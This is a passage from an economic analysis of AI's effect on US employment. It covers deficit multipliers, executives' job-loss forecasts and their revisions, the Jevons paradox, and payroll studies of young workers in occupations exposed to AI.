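In March 2026 Joseph Briggs, who co-leads global economics research at Goldman Sachs, expected fiscal policy to help steady the labour market. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), he forecast that growth would accelerate sharply in the first half of the year, partly because of "fiscal tailwinds", and that unemployment would edge up only to 4.5 percent. CBO (2026) also forecast in January that the tax law would strengthen hiring, and expected unemployment to reach 4.6 percent. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the accounting firm RSM, was more pessimistic. Pringle reports that he told clients in November 2025 that labour hoarding had ended and layoffs would rise, in a forecast of "low-hire, more-fire".

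Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than all of these forecasts, and layoffs stayed close to 1 percent of employment a month. These figures appear to support the fiscal explanation, but those for job growth and output do not. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month in the three months to November, while CBO had expected 122,000 a month in the third quarter and 78,000 in the fourth. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, about twice CBO's forecast.

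Spending was stronger than expected and hiring was weaker. Unemployment stayed low largely because few people were joining the labour force, which has more to do with immigration and retirement than with the deficit. Firms seem to have met the extra demand without many extra workers. This is consistent with their using AI to produce more with the same staff, but a single quarter of fast growth is weak evidence, and output per worker can rise for other reasons.

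### How much unemployment a deficit can offset

Estimating how many jobs a deficit creates takes two numbers. The first is the multiplier, the amount GDP rises for each dollar of stimulus. The second comes from Okun's law, a rule of thumb for converting changes in GDP into changes in unemployment. In its usual form, an extra 1 percent of GDP lowers the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

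With a multiplier of 1, a stimulus worth 0.5 percent of GDP raises GDP by 0.5 percent and lowers unemployment by about a quarter of a percentage point. US GDP is about 32 trillion dollars, so this would cost 160 billion dollars a year. The table applies the same rule to larger increases in unemployment, with a smaller multiplier for comparison.

| Rise in unemployment to offset | Stimulus needed, multiplier of 1 | Dollars a year, multiplier of 1 | Stimulus needed, multiplier of 0.5 |
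|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.5% of GDP | 160 billion | 1% of GDP |
| 0.6 points | 1.2% of GDP | 380 billion | 2.4% of GDP |
| 2 points | 4% of GDP | 1.3 trillion | 8% of GDP |
| 6 points (from 4 to 10 percent) | 12% of GDP | 3.8 trillion | 24% of GDP |

The 0.6 points are Goldman Sachs' base case, in which AI displaces 6 to 7 percent of workers over about ten years. Fiscal policy could easily hide an effect that small and gradual. The executives' forecasts would be much harder to hide. Preventing a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would take 12 percent of GDP on top of the existing deficit. The total would be about 18 percent, more than the government borrowed in 2020, and it would have to borrow that much every year for as long as the displaced workers lacked other jobs.

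The multiplier could well be lower than 1. CBO (2026), in a paper on the methods it used for the 2025 tax law, calculates that an extra dollar of demand adds a total of $1.15 to output over the first four quarters. Output then drops below where it would have been, because the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher to restrain inflation. After eight quarters the total gain is down to 50 cents, with a range of 17 to 83 cents. By these estimates, a stimulus that continues year after year would settle at a multiplier of about 0.5.

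A dollar of deficit also creates less than a dollar of initial demand if the recipient saves some of it. CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all additional income within the year, while other households spend two cents for each dollar added to their lifetime income. A tax cut for the well-off therefore raises employment much less than a government purchase of the same size.

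These low multipliers suit an economy close to full employment. If AI were pushing unemployment towards 10 percent, the Federal Reserve would have no reason to resist a stimulus. CBO uses larger multipliers when interest rates are near zero and the Federal Reserve is unlikely to respond. The 24 percent in the bottom row is therefore too pessimistic. Even with a multiplier of 2, the stimulus would cost 6 percent of GDP, or 1.9 trillion dollars a year.

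CBO estimates that the 2025 tax law raises GDP by 0.9 percent, which by Okun's rule lowers unemployment by just under half a point. The true reduction is probably smaller, because part of the added output comes from people choosing to work more. Without the law, unemployment might have been about 4.4 percent in late 2026. The whole deficit has a larger effect. If Congress had cut it from 6.2 percent of GDP to the 3 percent that CRFB recommends, and the Federal Reserve had done nothing to compensate, a multiplier of 1 implies unemployment of about 5.6 percent. That is noticeably higher than 4 percent, but still far below the forecasts of mass unemployment.

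Extra spending may also fail to reach the people who lost their jobs. Goldman Sachs finds that construction linked to data centres has added 216,000 jobs since 2022, and expects strong demand for electricians and engineers. Its analyst Evan Tylenda doubts that displaced office workers are well suited to these jobs. If a government tried to re-employ 10,000 insurance clerks by paying for power stations, it might mostly raise electricians' wages. EPI argues, however, that higher productivity raises incomes, that people spend most of the gain elsewhere, and that the government can make up any shortfall with ordinary fiscal and monetary policy. Even if that is right over ten years, it may do little to help a 55-year-old clerk.

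This arithmetic covers only the jobs that a deficit creates. Postponing layoffs could take a much smaller deficit. If firms make most of their cuts when sales fall, as they did around the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, the deficit need only be large enough to keep sales from falling. One or two percent of GDP might be enough in a year when the economy would otherwise have shrunk slightly. A modest stimulus could then delay many layoffs, but only until it ended.

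### Cutting costs while profits are high

A dollar saved is worth as much to shareholders in a good year as in a bad one. The heating company keeps its technicians in a boom because it can sell more repairs, but it doesn't sell the work of its payroll office. If software lets three people run a payroll that used to need five, the company would have to grow by two-thirds to keep the other two busy. Much of the work most exposed to AI is of this kind, including bookkeeping, scheduling and internal reporting. Any delay in cutting these jobs has to come from the cost of reorganising or from managers who neglect costs when profits are good.

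Some of the most profitable companies have not delayed job cuts. In November 2025, Chen Zhao, chief global strategist at the research firm Alpine Macro, described a "jobless profit boom", pointing to layoffs at Amazon, Meta and Salesforce while earnings were very strong. Zhao notes that in the past such cuts usually followed a fall in profits. Ma (2025), in *A 'jobless profit boom' has cemented a permanent loss in payrolls*, also reports Zhao's wider evidence that private employment was 5 percent below its pre-pandemic trend while profits were at record highs and productivity was growing more than twice as fast as in the previous decade. Zhao believes AI is the main cause.

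If Zhao is right, a boom does not protect workers, and the fiscal explanation explains much less. But the evidence for this is limited. Employment can fall short of its old trend without workers being displaced, because the trend assumes that the labour force would have kept growing as before. Zhao agrees that ageing and lower immigration have slowed that growth, and uses this to explain why unemployment has not risen. The slump in technology employment also began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when AI could do far less than it can now.

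In CBS News' *Corporate profits are soaring even as layoffs mount* (2025), Art Papas, who runs the recruitment software company Bullhorn, thinks that employers hired too many people after the pandemic and are correcting the mistake, and that investors reward them by bidding up their shares. The article puts job cuts in 2025 at nearly 1 million by early November. This presumably covers only cuts that companies announced, since an ordinary month has 1.6 million layoffs and discharges.

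Some technology companies also have an unusual motive for layoffs. In the column on Advisor Perspectives, Conor Sen observes that they are cutting costs to pay for their AI spending. Such a company is short of cash despite high profits, and may lay off people whom no software has replaced. Few heating companies have this motive, because few are building data centres, so Amazon's behaviour may be a poor guide to theirs. I count the technology layoffs as evidence that high profits do not prevent cuts, but not yet as evidence that other industries will follow.

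Another of Papas's points weakens the fiscal explanation more. He says companies feel freer to dismiss people now because replacements are easier to find than they were during the pandemic. In October 2026 there were 7.7 million vacancies for 7.1 million unemployed people, or about 1.1 each, compared with about two each in early 2022. An employer who kept surplus staff in 2022 for fear of being unable to rehire has less reason to do so in 2026, although the unemployment rate is similar.

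Tight labour markets can even encourage automation. When technicians are scarce, their wages rise, so software that does part of their work saves more money. This is consistent with the argument for delay, because a firm that cannot fill its vacancies may buy AI and remove the vacancies without dismissing anyone.

### Tax breaks for equipment

Some fiscal expansions make machines cheaper relative to workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US income and payroll taxes took roughly 25 to 34 percent of the cost of labour, while taxes on equipment and software took about 5 percent of the return after the 2017 tax cuts. They concluded that this difference leads firms to automate tasks that people could do almost as cheaply, and that taxing labour and capital at the best rates would raise employment by about 4 percent.

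The 2025 law allows full expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. Without it, a firm that buys a machine for 1 million dollars might deduct 200,000 a year for five years. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, either method saves 210,000 dollars in tax, but with full expensing the firm gets the whole saving in the first year. If the firm discounts future savings at 8 percent a year, the five-year schedule is worth only about 181,000 dollars today. Full expensing therefore makes the machine about 29,000 dollars, or 3 percent, cheaper.

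That is a small incentive, and in one respect it is fair, since firms could always deduct wages in full in the year they paid them. Machines' tax advantage comes mainly from payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages but not on software. Many firms also rent their AI by subscription, which they can deduct immediately under any rules. For them the law matters only if data centre owners pass on their own tax savings in lower prices.

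CBO expects the law's incentives to work mostly through investment, which it estimates will be 2.3 percent higher in 2027 as a result. This investment adds to demand and supports employment while firms are building and buying, but afterwards they own equipment that may need fewer people to run it. Borrowing for a larger pension or a tax cut for low earners would lengthen waiting lists without this side effect, so the purpose of the borrowing matters as well as the amount.

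Wray gives a more general reason to doubt that strong demand slows automation. He argues that firms introduce new technology largely by investing, and that they invest little when they see no demand for extra output. He blames weak demand since the 1970s for much of the disappointing productivity growth. If he is right, deficits speed up the adoption of AI. Growing sales could still delay the layoffs, but firms would then enter the next recession having already identified more of their surplus staff.

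### Inflation and interest rates

A deficit raises employment only while the economy has spare workers and equipment. After that, it mostly raises prices. CBO expected the 2025 law to reduce unemployment and increase inflation in the short term. In its January forecast, it named the law and the tariffs as the two reasons inflation would stay above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in 2026. CBO expects unemployment to settle at 4.2 percent in the early 2030s, and the November rate was already lower than that. The Federal Reserve would probably resist further stimulus.

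CBO estimated that the law would raise interest rates on government debt by up to 0.27 percentage points for three-month debt and up to 0.16 for ten-year debt. Those effects are small, but in October 2026 CRFB described a surge in interest rates and warned that interest costs would be much higher than CBO had projected. Higher rates make data centres and software projects more expensive to finance, which might slow the replacement of workers. They also discourage people from buying houses and cars, which brings closer the fall in sales that would give firms a reason to cut staff.

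CBO expected the law's boost to demand to fade in 2027 and 2028, and CRFB's *An Economic Sugar High Doesn't Mean Sustained Growth* compares it to the temporary lift from the tax cuts and spending increases of 2017 and 2018. Borrowing had not slowed by October 2026, when the monthly deficit was $409 billion by CBO's estimate, $125 billion more than a year earlier (Rainey 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*).

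### A link that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of fiscal policy on AI-related layoffs. CBO has estimated the 2025 law's effects on output, hiring and interest rates. Goldman Sachs credits fiscal policy with steadying the labour market overall. Sen forecasts that AI layoffs will be delayed until a bust, but attributes this to high profits and scarce computing power and doesn't mention the deficit. The claim that deficits are holding back AI layoffs is an inference from these separate findings.

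The closest evidence is Hershbein and Kahn's comparison of US cities after 2007. It suggests that supporting demand slows reorganisation, but it covers an older technology and mostly looks at hiring requirements rather than dismissals.

The tariff refunds might allow a partial test. Importers received them because of a court ruling unrelated to AI, while similar firms that buy their supplies at home received nothing. If managers neglect costs when money is plentiful, the importers should since have cut fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than those firms. The refunds brought in no customers, so the comparison would not measure the effect of longer waiting lists. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare places or industries where the 2025 law raised spending by different amounts.

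## 2023 to mid-2026: executives forecast mass unemployment, then revise

The view that government deficits are holding back AI layoffs assumes that AI would otherwise cause large layoffs. Much of that expectation came from company executives, who in 2025 and early 2026 forecast enormous losses of office jobs. By June 2026 several of them had softened their forecasts, and some had turned to an argument that is also a leading reason for thinking the losses will never come.

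### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Researchers had been estimating which jobs AI could affect since at least 2018, and by 2023 they were doing the same for language models. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,016 US occupations, which a government database breaks down into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would at least halve the time each task takes. If so, the task counted as exposed. On this measure, about 80 percent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half.

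These figures depend heavily on what software comes with the model. Based on human annotators' ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With other kinds of generative AI and purpose-built tools added, the share rose to as much as 49 percent. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, while jobs in manufacturing, farming and mining were less so. This is why nearly all the later forecasts are about white-collar work.

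Eloundou and colleagues did not predict that the 19 percent, or 31 million Americans, would lose their jobs. Their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and they made no prediction about timing. If exposed tasks take up half of an office worker's week and AI halves the time they take, it saves a quarter of the week. An office of four such workers could then do the same work with three people, or a third more work with four. Forecasting job losses also requires a judgement about which option employers will choose.

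### What the executives forecast

In May 2025, Dario Amodei forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as vulnerable. According to Axios, firms would first stop creating new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally use software in place of the remaining staff. The early stages are attrition, which is hard to see in layoff figures. Axios thought the change would come gradually and then suddenly, "perhaps next year", meaning 2026.

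In October 2026, 7.1 million people in a labour force of 170.7 million were out of work and looking for a job. At the 10 to 20 percent unemployment in Amodei's forecast, the number would be 17 to 34 million. The rate peaked at 10.0 percent after the financial crisis and at 14.8 percent in April 2020, so a rate in the upper half of his range would be the highest since the 1930s. His forecast window runs from May 2026, when the rate was a little over 4 percent, to May 2030. To reach 10 percent by the end of it, unemployment would have to grow by about 240,000 people every month, and to reach 20 percent, by about 640,000.

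Amodei's forecast of job losses only loosely matches his forecast of unemployment. There is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of economic scenarios from September 2026, classes 62 percent of US workers, or about 102 million people, as knowledge workers. The group includes managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. If about a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would add the 10 million unemployed needed for a 10 percent rate, provided none of the people displaced finds other work. For a 20 percent rate, more than half of all knowledge jobs would have to be entry-level. Reaching 20 percent would therefore take something more, such as losses among experienced staff or a slump as displaced workers cut their spending.

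Jim Farley, chief executive of Ford, made a broader forecast a few weeks later. He said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (Fortune, 2025). That would be 51 million of the country's 102 million white-collar workers, or about 30 percent of the labour force. He was arguing that American education puts too much emphasis on four-year degrees and too little on skilled trades. Farley gave no date, and TechSpot noted that he did not elaborate. Andy Jassy of Amazon made a narrower forecast at about the same time, telling employees that AI would "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years.

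In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reports his claim that AI would take over every task of office professionals, including lawyers and accountants, in 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. The forecast is about tasks, so it does not commit him to any number of lost jobs, although it is hard to see what work would remain for accountants if software did all their tasks.

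Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said more vaguely in the summer of 2025 that automation threatened entry-level work, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs*.

| Executive | Date | Forecast | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with unemployment at 10 to 20 percent | May 2030 |
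| Farley (Ford) | Summer 2025 | AI will replace half of all white-collar workers | No date given |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Summer 2025 | Automation threatens entry-level work | No date given |
| Suleyman (Microsoft) | February 2026 | AI will fully automate white-collar tasks | August 2027 |

People often misstate Amodei's forecast. Burleigh leaves out "entry-level" and gives it as half of white-collar jobs, and Mousicos gives it as all white-collar jobs. If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, Burleigh's version is five times as large as the original and Mousicos's is ten times as large. Amodei did not make some of the forecasts that critics now treat as refuted.

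### Revisions in both directions

Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and feared a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. In April the Miami Herald reported the same warning, with the same figures and timeframe of one to five years.

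On 5 May Amodei appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and spoke instead about work expanding. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce ten times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes this as a change of story, but also reports Amodei's qualification that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy in this way could cause "this big disruption".

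In the same month Altman told an audience at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had. He said that his "intuitions were just off" and, as Burleigh reports, that he was "delighted to be wrong". His admission was about timing, so it does not rule out later losses. Suleyman revised his forecast of the outcome itself, saying in a podcast released on 8 June that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles.

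By June 2026, Amodei had turned back towards his earlier view. In an essay published that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, which may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", but he gives no unemployment rate or date. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework organised around unemployment rates of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and higher. The company does not forecast which will occur, and says it cannot say how much displacement to expect. Lichtenberg (2026) traces these changes month by month in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, and contrasts them with the findings of Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who in July saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

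On 13 July, about a month after executives scaled back their forecasts, a group of economists and technology leaders told governments, companies and the public to prepare for AI's effect on the economy (Bramwell 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). The warning matters because not everyone in the group sells AI. It is weaker than Amodei's 2025 forecast, since large displacement need not mean high unemployment.

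Anthropic's three scenarios followed in September. They come from a model of the US economy up to 2030, which treats each job as a set of tasks that AI may speed up, take over or leave unchanged, and allows for new tasks. Anton Korinek, an economist who has written that labour might one day become "optional for the economy", helped build the model. Anthropic does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

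| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Jobs in knowledge work compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The model ends in the same year as Amodei's forecast window, and its unemployment rate reaches his range, near the bottom, only in the extreme scenario. That scenario assumes that AI affects about half of the tasks that knowledge workers did in 2025, does 90 percent of that work by itself and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Output is growing at 15 percent a year by the end of the model's period. In his 2025 interview, Amodei imagined an economy growing at 10 percent a year in which "20% of people don't have jobs", so he paired higher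 unemployment with slower growth than his company's economists do in that scenario.

In the model, displaced workers slowly move into occupations such as electrician or nurse, where a richer economy needs more people, which partly explains the gap. The model also leaves out recessions and falls in aggregate demand, either of which could make unemployment worse. Some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed.

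In the model, workers' share of income can also fall without mass unemployment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that workers in the extreme scenario collectively earn only as much as they would have without AI, although the economy is about a third larger. They receive about 20 trillion dollars in both cases: 45.2 percent of a 44.4 trillion dollar output with AI, or today's share of about 60 percent of a 33.5 trillion dollar output without it.

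News reports still carried Amodei's warning in late November. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) describes AI replacing "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, but Amodei's original warning was about half of them. The fair date to judge the forecast is May 2030, five years after the original warning, because the window would never close if it restarted each time someone repeated the forecast.

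### The Jevons paradox

The argument that Amodei borrowed in May is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist. Jevons observed that as steam engines needed less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. The argument about jobs replaces coal with labour. If AI lets a lawyer handle twice as many cases, legal work becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the country may end up with more lawyers.

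Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that AI makes each worker A times as productive and that the price falls in step, to 1/A of its old level. With an elasticity of e, customers buy A to the power e times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

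A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

A translation agency with 100 translators might double its output per person and so halve its price per page. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers order 2.83 times as many pages and the agency needs 141 translators. If it is 0.5, they order 1.41 times as many pages and the agency needs 71. If it is 1, orders double and the agency still needs 100.

Whether employment rises or falls depends on whether the elasticity of demand, which differs between products, is above or below 1. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. In the late nineteenth century, by contrast, farm productivity rose much faster than people's appetite for food, and farm employment collapsed. Tawil doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much.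 Even if they did, the elasticity in the formula would be 1, which would only keep the existing lawyers in work.

In his remark about the remaining 10 percent of the job, Amodei described how each person will spend the day but not how many people will be needed. He left out that a tenfold rise in productivity keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much.

The formula also assumes that prices fall as fast as productivity rises. A firm may keep part of the saving as profit, and it still has to pay its rent and its AI bill. Suppose output per translator doubles at an agency with 100 translators, but the price falls by only a quarter. An elasticity of 1.5 then raises orders by 54 percent, and the agency needs 77 translators, compared with 141 if the price had halved. To keep all 100, the elasticity would have to be about 2.4.

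Demand also takes time to respond. In the first months after a price cut, customers may hardly change what they buy, so employment falls nearly in proportion to the rise in productivity. Lichtenberg points out that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers at once, but that teller employment fell sharply over two decades. Growth in demand over twenty years does little to help someone who loses their job in the first year, which is why Amodei's caveat about speed weakens his reassurance.

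Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has done much to revive the paradox. In June 2026 he said there was "zero evidence" of job losses because of AI. Burleigh reports that Slok's examples of new demand include firms hiring specialists to install AI and data centre construction pushing up salaries. These jobs are a poor test of the paradox. People building data centres are making the technology, and their work would last only as long as the investment boom. A better test would be whether more or fewer people now work in a field such as translation or bookkeeping, where AI has cut the price.

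### When AI can do the whole job

The tasks AI cannot do limit how much it can raise a worker's output. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei cited it alongside Jevons. If AI does a share s of the job instantly and at no cost, the worker has the remaining 1 − s to do, so output per worker rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Putting that into the formula gives these changes in employment.

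| Share of the job that AI does | Output per worker | Employment if elasticity is 1.5 | Employment if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | +41% | −29% |
| 90% | 10 times | +216% | −68% |
| 99% | 100 times | +900% | −90% |
| 100% | No worker needed | −100% | −100% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows tenfold as automation nears completion and then drops to zero. The tenfold growth is implausible, since no market keeps the same elasticity while its price falls by 99 percent, but the final drop is real. More contracts mean more work for lawyers as long as a lawyer must check and sign each one. Once software does the drafting, checking and signing, extra demand requires more computing power but no more work from lawyers.

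A field can therefore gain jobs for years because of AI and then lose them quickly. Growing employment in an occupation highly exposed to AI is good evidence that people still do something essential in it, but not that they always will.

People whom AI replaces entirely would have to find work in other fields. Customers who save money on contracts will spend some of it elsewhere, perhaps on restaurants or nursing. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can find work doing what they are least bad at, because the better producer's time is limited. AI is limited by computing power, and if there is too little of it to do everything, some tasks will go to people, though the principle doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. Amodei suggests in his June essay that the pace of AI may overwhelm both Jevons's effect and comparative advantage.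 His objection is strongest if AI learns the jobs displaced workers are moving into before they finish retraining.

### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps. The alarmed, among whom Tawil places Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Tawil notes that the fear has reached politicians. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, calls AI-driven mass unemployment a potential crisis, and a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office warns that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, about three in five. The alarmed think that AI will soon do most of the tasks in most office professions, that employers will prefer it because it is cheaper, and that too few new jobs will follow. They also argue that earlier machines spread over decades and affected particular trades, whereas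 AI is improving within a few years across many fields at once, so a displaced paralegal cannot simply become a bookkeeper.

The patient camp expects the same kind of change to take several decades. It includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They doubt that AI is capable and reliable enough, and that firms can reorganise quickly. Tawil cites a test built from freelance projects that take a person several days, in which the best system in March 2026 matched human work on only about 4 percent of projects. AI has improved considerably since then, so their case now depends more on reliability and adoption. If software is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows which 1 percent is wrong, someone may still have to check all its output. Firms also keep their records in incompatible old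 systems, and the law often does not settle who pays when AI makes a mistake.

Optimists think AI will create more work than it removes. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan argue that new technology has always done so and that markets will manage it again. Autor and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson think it is possible if firms and governments use AI to extend what workers can do. They expect higher incomes and new kinds of business to add jobs, and existing jobs to shift towards the tasks that only people can do. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that bought industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased their employment by 23 percent, because they used the machines to make new products. That finding does not show what happened to workers at competitors that did not automate.

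The camps disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI and how strongly demand will respond to lower prices. Low unemployment in 2026 does little to settle this, because the patient and excited camps both expected it, as did anyone who thinks that firms are waiting for a recession. That last view combines the patient account of the boom with the alarmed account of what follows. Tawil allows for such a sequence, but with a research breakthrough as the trigger instead of a fall in sales.

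### Whether the forecasts serve the companies

Critics told Amodei in 2025 that he was "just hyping it up". A claim that software can do the work of half a firm's junior staff is also a sales pitch to the firm and to investors. The executives' later optimism has drawn the same suspicion. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Business Insider linked their softer tone to their companies' preparations to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind on the evidence, or may have found the warnings too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation.

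If self-interest can explain both the alarm and the reassurance, it is not much use for judging either. It also explains some of the warnings poorly. Farley runs a car company, not an AI company, and Amodei returned to warning of lasting job losses in June, when his company was courting investors and had reason to avoid the subject. Amodei has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which he said was not in his economic interest. That is weak evidence of sincerity, since proposing a tax costs nothing until a legislature takes it up. The optimists have interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Slok works for an investment firm.

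Amodei replied to sceptics by asking what would follow if the warnings were right. A better defence is that executives see new models months before anyone else and know how quickly they are improving. That helps them forecast what AI will be able to do, but it helps much less in predicting whether an insurer in Ohio will dismiss its clerks, which depends on the insurer's sales, its old computer systems and how its managers feel about layoffs. Altman says his mistake was about how many jobs would go. In all but their extreme scenario, Anthropic's economists, who work beside the people building the models, expect much less unemployment than Amodei forecast.

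## August 2025 to late 2026: studies of employment in jobs exposed to AI

Since August 2025, economists have published many studies of whether employers need fewer people because of AI. Most find that total employment in exposed occupations has held up. Several find that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties in those occupations, but economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

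### How economists look for an effect

Economists can't observe the economy of 2026 without AI, so they use occupations that AI barely affects as a stand-in. They rank occupations by exposure, most often with the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and split the ranking into fifths. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists proofreaders, programmers and translators among the most exposed occupations, and truck mechanics and power-line installers among the least. Economists then compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employment has grown by 4 percent in exposed occupations and 10 percent in unexposed ones, they estimate that AI reduced employment growth in exposed occupations by 6 percentage points. They call this method difference-in-differences.

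The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown equally without AI, which is doubtful. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and other changes affected those jobs in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back. A change in US tax law stopped firms from deducting the whole cost of software development at once, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The spread of remote work may also have made firms less willing to hire beginners.

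Economists try to rule out these other causes. They drop technology firms from the data to see whether the result holds, or compare occupations equally sensitive to interest rates. If their records identify the employer, they can compare exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, which cancels out anything affecting the whole firm, such as a lost contract. They also check the years before 2022, because groups whose employment was already diverging make a poor comparison.

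The ranking of occupations by exposure to AI is also uncertain. According to a review for Brookings, a Washington research institute, several clerical occupations score high on exposure although their workers make little use of AI.

### The Stanford payroll study

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed with ADP throughout. Comparing jobs within the same firm, they found that by September 2025 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers was stable. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its peak in late 2022.

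The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data to June, puts the gap at 19 percent. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

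By the simple calculation, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. The 16 percent figure can't be compared with the 19 percent because it came from the comparison within firms. That comparison has become less convincing. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors improved their matching of job titles to occupations and applied the sample rules of their first release to the newer data. For the most exposed fifth, the estimated fall was about 5 percent, small enough to be chance, compared with 11 percent in the first release. For the next most exposed fifth, it was about 12 percent, slightly more than before.

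There is no sign of a general loss of jobs. Employment among workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from unexposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. Employers seem to have reduced their junior staff by not replacing people who left. California may be a partial exception, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims there that suggests exposed graduates face more layoffs.

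The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to its model, Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work through it with the model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation above average on this measure lost roughly 10 percent of its young workers relative to an average one, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly work with the model, employment of young workers showed no such decline, and employment of workers in their forties was slightly higher.

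Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that beginners mostly offer knowledge from books, which AI can reproduce, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. A long-serving accountant, for example, knows which client's invoices to distrust. The data support this idea only weakly. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the link is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation.

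### Is AI the cause?

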